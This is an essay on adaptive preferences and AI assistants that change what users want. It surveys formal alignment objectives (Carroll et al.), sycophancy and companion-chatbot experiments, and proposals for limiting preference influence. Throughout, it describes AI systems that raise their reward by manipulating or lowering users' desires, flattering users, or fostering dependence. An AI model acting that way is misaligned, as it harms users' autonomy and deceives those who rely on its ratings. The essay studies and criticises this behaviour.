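This scale doesn't simply use the desires before a change, or those after it, as the standard. In Nadia's case, whichever activity she is used to, the other is not an improvement. But a series of small steps, each welcome at the time, might lead from quick stories to the novel. If von Weizsäcker's conditions hold, no such series would lead back, and the novel would rank higher even though Nadia wouldn't swap while she was used to making quick stories.

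He treats such a series as progress by assuming that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know their preferences will change on the way. He considers this assumption weak, and it may be weak for a shopper whose income keeps rising. But if the steps led the other way, Nadia might refuse the first because she could see where they were going. An assistant that gradually shifted her preferences would offer her steps of this kind.

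The theorem doesn't resolve Sen's objection that deprived people's preferences are a bad measure of how well off they are, because von Weizsäcker builds his scale entirely from preferences. If no series of steps that Miriam would welcome leads her to books, the scale gives her no reason to start reading. His conditions also exclude people who have become so content with little that they want no more of anything. In his basic model, a person's tastes depend only on what she has consumed, whereas Nussbaum's women learned what to want from other people.

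His own examples show how much this leaves out. He mentions that the Prussian kings had to work hard to induce or force their subjects to eat potatoes, which the subjects then came to prefer. He also welcomes entrepreneurs who introduce things that most people would have rejected beforehand but later approve of. These changes aren't improvements by people's earlier preferences, so if we call them improvements, we are relying on the later ones. More recently, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) calls it a "manipulation externality" when one agent's strategic action changes how another forms preferences. It argues that markets can fail for this reason even after we have decided which of a person's preferences count.

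### Eight objectives for an assistant

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI system that can change its user's preferences. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The reward function, which measures how good each step is, normally stays the same.

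Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates a step. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both θ and the outside world. Nadia has two possible values of θ, one in which she wants to write the novel and one in which she wants quick stories. No course of action is best under both reward functions, so the designer has to decide which evaluations count.

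Let R(θ, t) be the value of month t as judged by someone in cognitive state θ. Three of the objectives differ only in which θ they use:

- initial reward = the sum of R(θ at the start, t) over all months
- real-time reward = the sum of R(θ in month t, t) over all months
- final reward = the sum of R(θ at the end, t) over all months

If the assistant shifts Nadia's desires, her real-time reward is −2 for the first month and 8 for each of the other nine, for a total of 70. If it helps her instead, she keeps her present desires and the total is 40. The next table applies all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

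| Objective | Which desires judge the result | What Nadia's assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has in each month | Shifts her |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Shifts her |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Helps |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Helps |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has in each month, but the assistant may not change how they develop | Helps |
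| Myopic reward | Those she has this month, ignoring later months | Helps |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer chooses | Helps or shifts her, depending on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, compared with doing nothing | Leaves her alone |

Carroll and colleagues think that training recommender systems on clicks over time resembles the real-time objective. They compare the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after seeing it. They acknowledge that these comparisons are loose, since the developers of these methods mostly didn't have changing preferences in mind.

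A system that looks less far ahead may have no incentive to shift Nadia's desires. Over two months, helping her earns a real-time reward of 8 and shifting her desires earns 6, but over three months helping earns 12 and shifting earns 14. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two sets of desires, where actions have predictable effects and the change can't be reversed. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward will make the change if it looks far enough ahead and the user's average reward afterwards can be higher than any average she could have without the change.

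But a short horizon can also encourage influence. A myopic objective favours clickbait, which gets a high reward immediately and only later makes users lose trust in the recommendations. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. If a video site always picks the next video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and keeps retraining on the results, it can end up behaving as if it had planned the whole session.

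### Protecting the desires a person starts with

Under four objectives, the assistant should help Nadia, but each objective gives the wrong result in other cases. For example, if she had already wanted quick stories when she first met the assistant, an assistant maximising initial reward would try to keep her that way, and would push her back if she later returned to the novel of her own accord. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

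A system that optimizes initial reward can also change the desires it is supposed to serve. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant persuades him to become a poet, he will hate it. By the standard of his original ambition, the assistant should persuade him anyway and then keep him writing. The example also qualifies Forrester's claim that losing a desire is nearly always bad by the standard of that desire, because Derek can fulfil his ambition only by coming to hate being a poet.

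The natural shifts objective makes the same mistake about Derek, because it uses the desires he would have had without the assistant, and he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The constrained objective avoids this mistake by forbidding any influence on how desires develop, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues try, it permits only doing nothing. If working on the novel with an assistant made Nadia more ambitious, this objective would rule out helping her. It would also rule out much teaching and therapy.

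Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a system to influence a user only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of desires she could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved by one set of desires without becoming worse by another. They relate this to a debate about nudges, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein defend a nudge if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. Pettigrew replies that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing her preferences, so a nudge should have her approval both before and after.

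This test works well for someone like Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. The test works badly for Nadia. Helping her fails it because the help scores −10 by the desires she would have if she loved quick stories. But she would have those desires only if the assistant gave them to her, so it seems wrong to let them rule out the help she wants now.

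The result would be even stranger if the assistant could change course from month to month. Eight months of help and two of quick stories would score 28 by Nadia's present desires and 8 by the others, so that plan would pass. The assistant would then have to distract her for two months to compensate a version of her that would exist only because of the distraction.

### The same numbers, opposite judgements

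Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a user in her original state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores being left alone at 25 and further influence at 20. She would always rather be left alone, but the system keeps influencing her until the last step because this keeps her in the state with the higher scores.

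A subjectivist who adds up satisfactions has the same problem. He could reply that if the scores are comparable, she is better off at 20 than at 5, whatever she thinks of how she got there. Carroll and colleagues doubt that we can compare scores this way, and think the system should respect any judgement she holds in all her states.

Their most important example for the dispute about subjectivism is a pair of cases modeled with the same actions, changes of state and rewards. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows them to him, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she will be glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone and, with more hesitation, that the trainer should nudge Diana. No objective that uses only the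 structure of the model can give both answers.

An objective theorist can explain the difference by saying that exercise is good for people and believing conspiracy theories is not. A subjectivist has to explain it by facts about Bob and Diana that the model leaves out. Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent preferences about one's own preferences. Bob's new desires may depend on false beliefs, which an idealiser would correct.

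Later work also looks beyond the numbers to judge changes in preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. To tell them apart, designers would need to know how the change came about, for example whether the person had thought the matter through. ParetoUD tends to permit only inaction, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the model, concludes from this that caution isn't enough without some way to evaluate changes in preferences.

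These additions would probably settle Bob's case and might settle Diana's, but they may not settle Nadia's. Suppose she has no views about which desires she ought to have, and no false beliefs about novels or quick stories before or after the change. Suppose also that the assistant tells her exactly what it is doing, and that she tries the stories out of curiosity. A subjectivist can then judge the change only by her earlier and later desires, which conflict.

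## What differs when an AI system does the adapting

Nadia's new taste for quick stories isn't an adaptive preference, because nobody took the novel away from her. Elster also distinguished deliberate manipulation from sour grapes, because manipulation comes from somebody else and not from the person's own frustration. Whether the sour grapes argument covers software that changes what its users want therefore depends on how the software changes it.

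### Three ways to lose interest in reading

Suppose Ruth's council cancels the evening class and instead gives a voice assistant to everyone who can't read. The assistant reads letters aloud, fills in forms and answers questions. Ruth had become curious about reading again when she heard about the class, but a year later her curiosity is gone. The assistant could have caused this by narrowing her options, as a side effect of helping her, or because training rewarded it for changing what she wants.

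In the narrowing case, the assistant has no lessons and offers to read to Ruth whenever she asks for one. With the class gone, she can't learn anywhere else, and she gets used to that. Her indifference is adaptive in the ordinary sense. The assistant is only the constraint she adapts to, like the high vine in the fable of the fox and the grapes. Elster's point that such indifference can't justify the exclusion therefore applies to the council without changes, as does Sen's warning about measuring benefit by contentment. A system can also narrow what people see without changing their options. If the stories it picks for Ruth never include a woman who learned to read at fifty, she may come to believe that nobody does, and a preference based on such a belief is adaptive too.

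In the side-effect case, the assistant offers lessons, and nobody has scored it on what Ruth wants. But it reads her sister's letters to her so quickly and pleasantly that Ruth loses patience with learning the alphabet. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe how this can happen in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. What people do depends on their preferences but also changes them, and people tend to prefer activities they find easy. A recommendation system that aims only at clicks can start a loop in which each click changes the preferences that lead to the next. Elster's account of adaptation doesn't cover Ruth here, because no option has closed. Nussbaum's does, because Nussbaum asks what a person has stopped wanting, and literacy is on her list however Ruth lost interest in it.

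In the training case, the developers adjust the assistant again and again to earn higher ratings. People who are struggling with the alphabet tend to give low ratings, while people who have decided that they manage perfectly well without it give high ones. Replies that tell Ruth how well she manages therefore become more common, although nobody at the company wrote them or wants her to stay illiterate. (The ratings have to come after the replies have had their effect. If users only rate single answers, training won't reward a change that takes months, unless the company also trains on what people do later.)

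Objections to manipulation fit the training case better than objections to adaptation. Elster agreed with Isaiah Berlin that people don't become free when someone conditions them to stop wanting things, because their wants are then no longer fully autonomous. Colburn could add that the influence is covert if Ruth couldn't stay indifferent after learning why the assistant keeps reassuring her. But Berlin and Elster were thinking of someone who decides what other people will want, and nobody at this company has made such a decision.

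These cases may be hard to tell apart in practice. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) points out that once a system keeps learning from its users, we can't easily tell whether it has learned something about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. If Ruth stops asking for lessons in the sixth month, the company's records will show only that she stopped, whichever of these happened.

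### What a score adds to circumstance

In the fable of the sour grapes, the vine gains nothing when the fox changes his mind about the grapes. Rulers do gain from contented subjects, but on Elster's account that gain doesn't explain why the subjects are contented.

Training an AI assistant on ratings differs from both the vine and the rulers. Training reinforces whichever replies raise the score, so if a reply raises the score by making Ruth want less, that effect explains why the assistant keeps giving it. This can happen without anyone intending it, so Elster's doubt that rulers could lower people's wants on purpose is no reassurance.

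Suppose Ruth's rating of the assistant is 10 minus the gap between the help she wants and the help she gets. If she wants 9 and gets 5, she gives it a 6. The company could earn a 10 by raising its help to 9, or by leaving the help at 5 while her wants fell to 5. The second way may cost the company much less. Living in a town without a school may also leave people wanting little, but no one there tries out ways of getting them to want less and keeps the ones that work.

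However, a score doesn't always push wants down. A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising gains when people use its product more, so its system scores higher if Ruth wants to use it more. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants that they help "to induce, intensify, or narrow". A system can do several of these at once. For example, Ruth may become fonder of her assistant every month while she cares less about anything it can't give her.

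A system can also tailor its influence and repeat it every day. Ruth's town told all its girls much the same thing, and some of them presumably didn't believe it. An assistant could find out which reassurance works on Ruth and use a different one on Miriam. This might also make recovery harder, though that is only a guess. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh had the same bad water and could complain about it together. People whose wants have shrunk in different ways, through private conversations, would have fewer shared experiences to compare.

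When an AI system does the adapting, there is also someone to hold responsible. A company chose the score and can change it, whereas nobody is accountable for a drought. This differs more from the fox's case than from Ruth's, because Ruth's family also had a choice about keeping her at home. At the company, a few people make a choice that may affect millions, and they may have records of its results. If they learn that their assistant is putting people off reading and carry on, they can no longer call it an accident. If they wronged Ruth by making her indifferent, they also have no right to use her indifference as an excuse for withholding what they owe her.

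But none of this makes the lost interest any worse for Ruth. The score and the tailoring affect how often and how completely people's wants change, and responsibility affects whom they can blame. So a subjectivist can condemn the company and still hold that Ruth loses nothing by not reading, if she no longer wants to read and never would again. This verdict is odd, but it is easier to accept because complete adaptation seems to be rare among deprived people. It would be harder to accept if a popular AI product could cause complete adaptation in large numbers of people.

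### Teachers, friends and advertisers

A good teacher also sets out to change what people want. She adjusts her methods to each pupil, keeps at it for years, and answers to a school that judges her by results. If influence were objectionable just because it was deliberate, tailored and repeated, we would have to object to her. Elster thought that if you try something you expected to dislike and find that you like it, ethics "positively required" that your new preference should count. An assistant that talked Ruth into trying one lesson would help her in the way that SEWA's videos helped poor women in Gujarat.

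An assistant that never influenced what people want would also be useless. Franklin and colleagues argue that people's surroundings, abilities and habits all shape their preferences, and any helpful system changes at least one of these. If the assistant makes it easy for Ruth to send letters, she will send more of them and may come to enjoy it.

So we need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Franklin and colleagues suggest looking at people's second-order desires and their preferences about how their wants change. Ruth might be glad if a friend, or an assistant, talked her into lessons, and angry to find that a product had talked her out of them because this improved its ratings. The suggestion works well for Ruth, who once wanted to read, but less well for Esther, because the upbringing that made her want to obey also taught her to approve of that desire.

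Friends also flatter us and sometimes talk us out of things that would be good for us, but they have other people to think about and usually get bored of agreeing. Advertisers are a closer match, since companies pay them to change what we want. But most advertising tries to make us want more, and we generally know its purpose. Ruth relies on her assistant to read her post and has no reason to treat its reassurances as a sales pitch. This is only a difference of degree, as Crisp's example of hidden frames of ice cream shows.

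The comparison with teachers also shows where the fault lies. A teacher whose pay depended entirely on her pupils' ratings would be tempted to ask less of them and to tell them that they were doing fine. She would have the same incentive as Ruth's assistant, without any software. The objection is therefore not to influence, or to machines that influence people, but to rewarding anyone for satisfaction that they can raise by lowering what people want. (What to reward instead is a further question.)

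### How much preferences move by themselves

Experiments on whether AI systems change people's attitudes in these ways have to allow for the fact that people's answers change anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this in 404 members of the public, who took part in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in their number of children, their drinking and the years a transplant would give them. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and people changed their answers to these between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

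No AI system tried to influence anyone in this study, so it doesn't show AI changing what people prefer. It also concerned strangers' kidneys, not what people wanted for themselves. But it does give reason for caution about before-and-after surveys. If a company surveyed its users before and after six months with an assistant and found that 12% of their answers had changed, that could easily have happened without the assistant. Even a steady drift is hard to interpret. Some participants in the study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, and they may have been working out what mattered to them or just getting tired. To show that a system has changed people's preferences, researchers need a comparison group that used a different system or none.

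### One conversation with a flatterer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had such comparison groups. They first measured how much chatbots flatter people. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

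Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set to be either flattering or frank. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

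| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right, flattered group compared with frank group | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 2.07 points higher | 1.34 points lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.55 points higher | 1.04 points lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.03 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

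These are changes in belief and intention. The effect was smallest when people discussed their own lives, as we might expect, since they already knew a good deal about the quarrel. The effect is also a difference between two chatbots, so part of it may come from the frank one making people readier to apologise rather than the flattering one making them less ready.

People nevertheless trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025, people also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would make it more flattering.

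Telling people whether a reply came from a person or an AI system made no significant difference to its effect. This doesn't count against Colburn's view that an influence stops being covert when we see how it works, because people learned only who was speaking. To see how the influence worked, they would need to know that somebody had chosen the reply because it took their side.

The result closest to sour grapes in these experiments is the drop in willingness to make up, though nobody came to want less because they had less. Someone who has lost a friend may decide the friendship wasn't worth having after a chatbot tells them the friend was to blame. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after a single exchange, so we don't know whether anyone later stopped missing their friend.

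### A month with a companion

The most useful evidence about desires comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To vary how strongly a chatbot's replies invite friendship while changing as little else as possible, they found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that goes with friendly, self-revealing replies. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm.

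The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions of the chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about British politics. Some, also chosen at random, had a chatbot that could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

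At first people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. The difference in attachment grew over the month, with users of the warmer versions reporting about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues also found these users about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, after allowing for how keen they had been at the start. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

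This is a change in desire, and we can attribute it to the chatbot because the versions were randomly assigned. The change is modest, and most people's feelings were consistent. About 45% came to like their chatbot more and miss it more. But 23% missed it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

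These people are like Parfit's addict, but milder cases. On a simple desire theory, a chatbot that strengthens someone's wish to talk to it and then talks to her has benefited her, even if she enjoys it less each week. On Heathwood's version, the conversations would benefit her only to the extent that they still appealed to her. Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being showed no discernible benefit from a month with a warm chatbot. That fits the suspicion that wanting the conversations more did people little good, though a desire theorist needn't accept that such questionnaires measure benefit.

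The experiment supports the side-effect route more directly than the training route, because Kirk and colleagues set the warmth themselves and didn't train the model on its users' ratings. They do connect their results to training, since developers usually collect ratings on short, isolated conversations, where warmth looks most attractive and raters can't know how they will feel after weeks of use. In a separate comparison of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, newer models scored higher for relationship-seeking behaviour, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was warmer than Llama's default, though not quite as warm as the version people became most attached to. The increase is what we would expect if ratings reward warmth, but developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

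The chatbot also changed people's beliefs. Those who used the warmer versions thought of the chatbot as somewhat more like a friend than a tool, and became slightly more likely to believe that AI is conscious. Memory had almost no effect on liking, attachment or well-being, although people could tell when their chatbot remembered them. So the trial gives little support to the fear that tailoring makes influence much stronger. But remembering someone's news is a weak form of tailoring, and nobody designed the memory to change what people wanted.

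In this experiment, the chatbot increased participants' desire for more of the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues did not study a group of people who lacked something and might have stopped wanting it.

A much smaller study comes nearer to that. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) collected diaries and interviews from 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants said the relationships made them feel better and taught them social skills, but also felt like a drug they couldn't quit. They reported less interest in romance with people, but they also expected more from any future partner and felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well.

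A lonely man who stops wanting a girlfriend because he thinks he will never have one, and whose AI companion makes this easier to bear, has adapted much as the fox did with the grapes. But he may instead have stopped wanting one because he found something he likes better, like Dorsey's trumpet player who turns to the trombone. The higher expectations suggest something other than resignation, since resigned people usually expect less. A woman who has learned from a considerate chatbot that she needn't put up with contempt has learned something Vasanti would have been glad to know earlier. The study had only 16 participants and no comparison group, so it can't establish how common any of these changes is or whether the companions caused them. Some users say they have lost a desire for something many people think important, but the study doesn't show that they lost it because they couldn't have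 it.

### What users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied what people approve of in ordinary use, rather than in experiments they agreed to join. It looked at conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and concentrated on those that could weaken users' control over their own lives by distorting their perception of reality, their value judgements or their actions. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual when the potential for this was moderate or severe.

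The ratings differed where the distortion had actually happened. Users whose beliefs had become distorted still approved more than usual, but those whose value judgements or actions had become distorted approved much less than usual. This is encouraging in one way, because it suggests that people often notice and mind when an assistant has led them to do something that isn't really their own choice.

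A thumbs down can reveal that an assistant has partly changed what a user values, but it would miss a complete change, which is the kind that matters most to the argument against subjectivism. A user who objects to what an assistant has led her to do must still have some standard of her own that the assistant hasn't changed. If the assistant had changed that too, she would presumably have given a thumbs up, just as someone who doesn't know her belief is false has no reason to complain about it.

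The study's ratings are also limited because a thumbs up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The ratings show approval but give no sign that users' desires had changed or that anybody had learned to want less. *Who's in Charge?* warns that training on such approval could encourage the conversations it identifies as worrying. The training route remains a possibility rather than a measured effect, because neither this study nor the experiments by Cheng and by Kirk trained a model on users' ratings and then tracked what the users wanted.

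### Looking for the lowered desire

The one clear experimental change in desire is thus an increase. This may be partly because companies earn money from use, so they have most reason to encourage a desire for the product. That is also the desire researchers ask about. Kirk and colleagues asked people how much they wanted AI companionship, but someone's wish for human company, or for a skill the chatbot had made unnecessary, could fade without affecting their answer.

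Lowered desires should be easier to detect among an AI assistant's users than they were at the brick kiln. To learn whether Jayamma had really stopped preferring a better job, somebody would have had to offer her one. The company behind Ruth's assistant could easily make the equivalent offer. It could add reading lessons for a randomly chosen half of the users who had stopped asking for them, tell those users about the lessons, and count how many took them up. It would also need to offer the lessons to similar people who had never had the assistant. If many of those people signed up and few of the assistant's users did, the company would have good evidence that its product had changed what its users wanted. It would still have to find out whether they had stopped wanting lessons because they had learned something about reading or because they had got used to doing without it.

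## What an AI system should aim at if it can change what users want

In the version of Ruth's story where the voice assistant offers reading lessons, she told it on her first day that she wanted to learn to read. She practised most evenings for two months and got halfway through the alphabet. But practice was slow, and the assistant would read aloud any letter she received as soon as she asked. By the end of the year she had given up. She now says she doesn't miss the lessons, and she means it. If the company scores the assistant by how satisfied she is, the assistant will score very well.

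A better target would have to specify what the assistant should do now that Ruth has lost interest. It would also have to cover the months when her interest was fading, which is harder.

### Old desires, ideal desires and desires about desires

The company could record what Ruth wanted on the first day and score the assistant by that from then on. The assistant would gain nothing by changing her wants, and it would still bring up the alphabet in December. Carroll and colleagues object that this target locks people into their old desires. For deprived people, the target also depends too much on when the assistant arrives. If it had arrived a month before news of the evening class revived Ruth's curiosity, the record would show a woman with no interest in books, and the assistant would have to protect her indifference. It would have to protect her neighbour Miriam's indifference whenever it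 arrived. A child who grows up with an assistant may have no earlier desires to record.

Another possible target is what Ruth would want if she knew more and had thought it through properly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system might estimate this by modelling her as someone who reasons with limited time and attention, then working out what she would want if she thought harder. Flattering Ruth into giving up her lessons wouldn't help the assistant meet this target, because a well-informed Ruth wouldn't be fooled.

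But the assistant has only Ruth's behaviour to go on. She may have stopped practising because she found that she doesn't care about reading, or because she does care but has little patience for slow progress. Franklin and colleagues report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that observation alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. The designer therefore has to assume something about Ruth's rationality, and that assumption may decide whether the assistant encourages her to continue. A company that earns more when she relies on its product has a reason to pick the assumption that suits it, and nobody can check that assumption by asking the ideal Ruth.

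Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that this target gives no guidance when a person's values have really changed, whether through drift, choice, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. Her new wants are then no better informed than her old ones. That may be true of Ruth, who knew in January roughly what she knows in December.

Franklin and colleagues argue that the conditions for ideal reflection express preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true wants come out when they are excited, and would not trust a decision they made when calm and fully informed. This gives designers another reason to consult people's own views about how their wants should change. The assistant could ask Ruth on the first day what it should do if she began to lose interest. Suppose she asks for a reminder every Sunday, and tells it not to read her sister's letters aloud until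 she has tried the first line herself. When her interest fades, the assistant can follow her instructions without a theory of what is good for her.

This is the most attractive target that relies on attitudes, but it works only for people who have a view about how their wants should change. Instructions also become outdated. By autumn Ruth may be sick of the reminders and cancel them. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. That is sensible, but somebody has to compare the two, and the assistant has been influencing both all year. If Ruth cancels after a fair try, she has probably changed her mind, but her first-day instructions deserve more weight if she cancels because the assistant keeps telling her how well she manages.

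### Limiting how far wants may move

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran borrow from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. They treat the path of a user's preferences as something for designers to keep within limits. The system still tries to improve the user's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- Her short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
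- She should endorse the path when she looks back from the end of it.
- The system may shift her preferences only so far.
- It may not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Ruth's case passes some of these conditions too easily. She endorses her year when she looks back in December. The condition about factual beliefs would rule out telling her that nobody learns to read at her age, but it doesn't cover value judgements, so "you're fine as you are" might pass. The condition about conflict could even favour the wrong assistant, because Kanwal and Tran add up the conflict over the whole path. If Ruth keeps struggling with the alphabet, she may feel torn every evening for a year. An assistant that talked her out of learning to read in the first week would have spared her most of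 that conflict.

The limit on influence therefore has most of the work to do. To apply it, the designer compares the preferences that a user would be expected to have under the system's policy, π, with those she would have under a baseline policy, π₀:

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences under π and under π₀

The gap may never exceed a set maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time may not exceed a budget. (Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change. As they write it, it limits the size of the gap, which protects people better. A speed limit of one point a month would let an assistant wear away half a point every month until nothing was left.)

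The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for Ruth's and Miriam's interest in reading after a year. In this example, the maximum gap is 2 and the budget is ignored.

| User | With the assistant | Baseline: no help | Baseline: human tutor |
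|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Miriam | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Compared with no help, the assistant changed Ruth's interest by only 1, since her interest would have faded anyway once the council cancelled the class. The limit permits that but forbids what the assistant did for Miriam, whose interest rose by 5. Compared with a tutor, the gaps are 6 for Ruth and 0 for Miriam, so the limit now forbids what the assistant did in Ruth's case and permits what it did in Miriam's.

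Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Using a tutor as the baseline works better in these cases, but we would choose it only if we already thought it good for people to want to read more. The system also needs a goal to pursue within the limits. Kanwal and Tran call this goal "true experienced well-being" and include both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences in it, but they don't specify how much each counts.

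### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should stop treating preferences as the target. They would judge an AI assistant by the standards of a good assistant, just as we judge teachers and doctors by the standards of their roles. In their view, developers already do this more than they admit. People who compare answers for an AI company are usually judging which one is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would like to receive. Their choices are evidence from which the model learns those standards.

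On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. If a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them, and it won't help her harm other people. Such an assistant would have noticed in the spring that Ruth was practising less, told her so, offered an easier pace and accepted her answer. Lowering her wants wouldn't improve its score if whoever applies the standards looks at the whole year and not at single replies.

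The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect them to agree more easily on rules than on one scale for ranking every outcome. When harmful content is being judged, the researchers would let developers give more say to the people it harms most, partly because those people know more about the harm. By the same reasoning, women who learned to read late should have a large say in how an assistant treats Ruth.

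But adapted preferences can shape an agreement too. If Ruth's town had negotiated the rules when she was a girl, nearly everybody might have agreed that an assistant needn't teach girls to read, including many of the girls. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a demanding standard, under which an agreement is fair only if nobody affected could reasonably reject it. That would probably rule out the town's agreement, but only because it is unreasonable to expect girls to go without schooling, which is very close to Nussbaum's claim that they have a right to it.

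Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that negotiation burdens communities with working out and explaining their values, so those with weaker institutions may do worse. Li cites a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own. It therefore matters who takes part, and people who can't read are easy to leave out.

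When the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost if each runs a system that serves its own goals, as long as outsiders don't suffer much. This makes sense for two companies. But Ruth's loss of interest hurts hardly anyone else, so the fallback would give her an assistant that serves her goals, even though the assistant changed them.

### Keeping a way back

Drawing on Sen and Nussbaum, Ruan measures value by what people are lastingly able to do and be, compared with what would otherwise have happened. This includes having meaningful options, understanding their consequences, and being able to refuse, to leave, and to change their goals. Ruan also sets floors, minimum levels below which no gain elsewhere can compensate. One of them protects people from manipulation and guarantees them meaningful consent, a way out and an appeal to a human. If the assistant manipulated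 Ruth into giving up her lessons, even a perfect satisfaction rating couldn't make up for it.

An assistant designed this way would save her progress and resume the lessons whenever she asked. It would tell her plainly that she is less likely to learn if it reads everything to her, and it would let her move to another product or a human teacher without losing her letters. It could do all this without determining which of her desires is the true one.

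This suits the months after Ruth has lost interest, because it demands nothing of her. It helps less in the months before, since every option can stay open while she loses interest. The ability to revise one's ends would have to mean more than having options available, and it is hard to say how a company would measure that ability.

Ruan also advises against using the theory directly as a model's reward, because any measure used as a target tends to be gamed. An assistant scored on Ruth's sense of freedom might learn to make her feel free without making her freer. Ruan prefers hard limits, several separate indicators, independent monitoring and reversible deployments. These precautions seem right, but the company still needs a target for training its assistant.

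### Writing the list and facing the person who rejects it

An objective target gives weight to Ruth's reading only because somebody put education on the list. It would help Nadia less, who gave up her novel for quick stories, because no plausible list mentions novels, and if it mentioned creative work, her quick stories might qualify. Lists are also easy to dispute. Ruan's has six kinds of well-being (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary), and many people would reject spiritual well-being or deny that the state of the planet is part of their own good.

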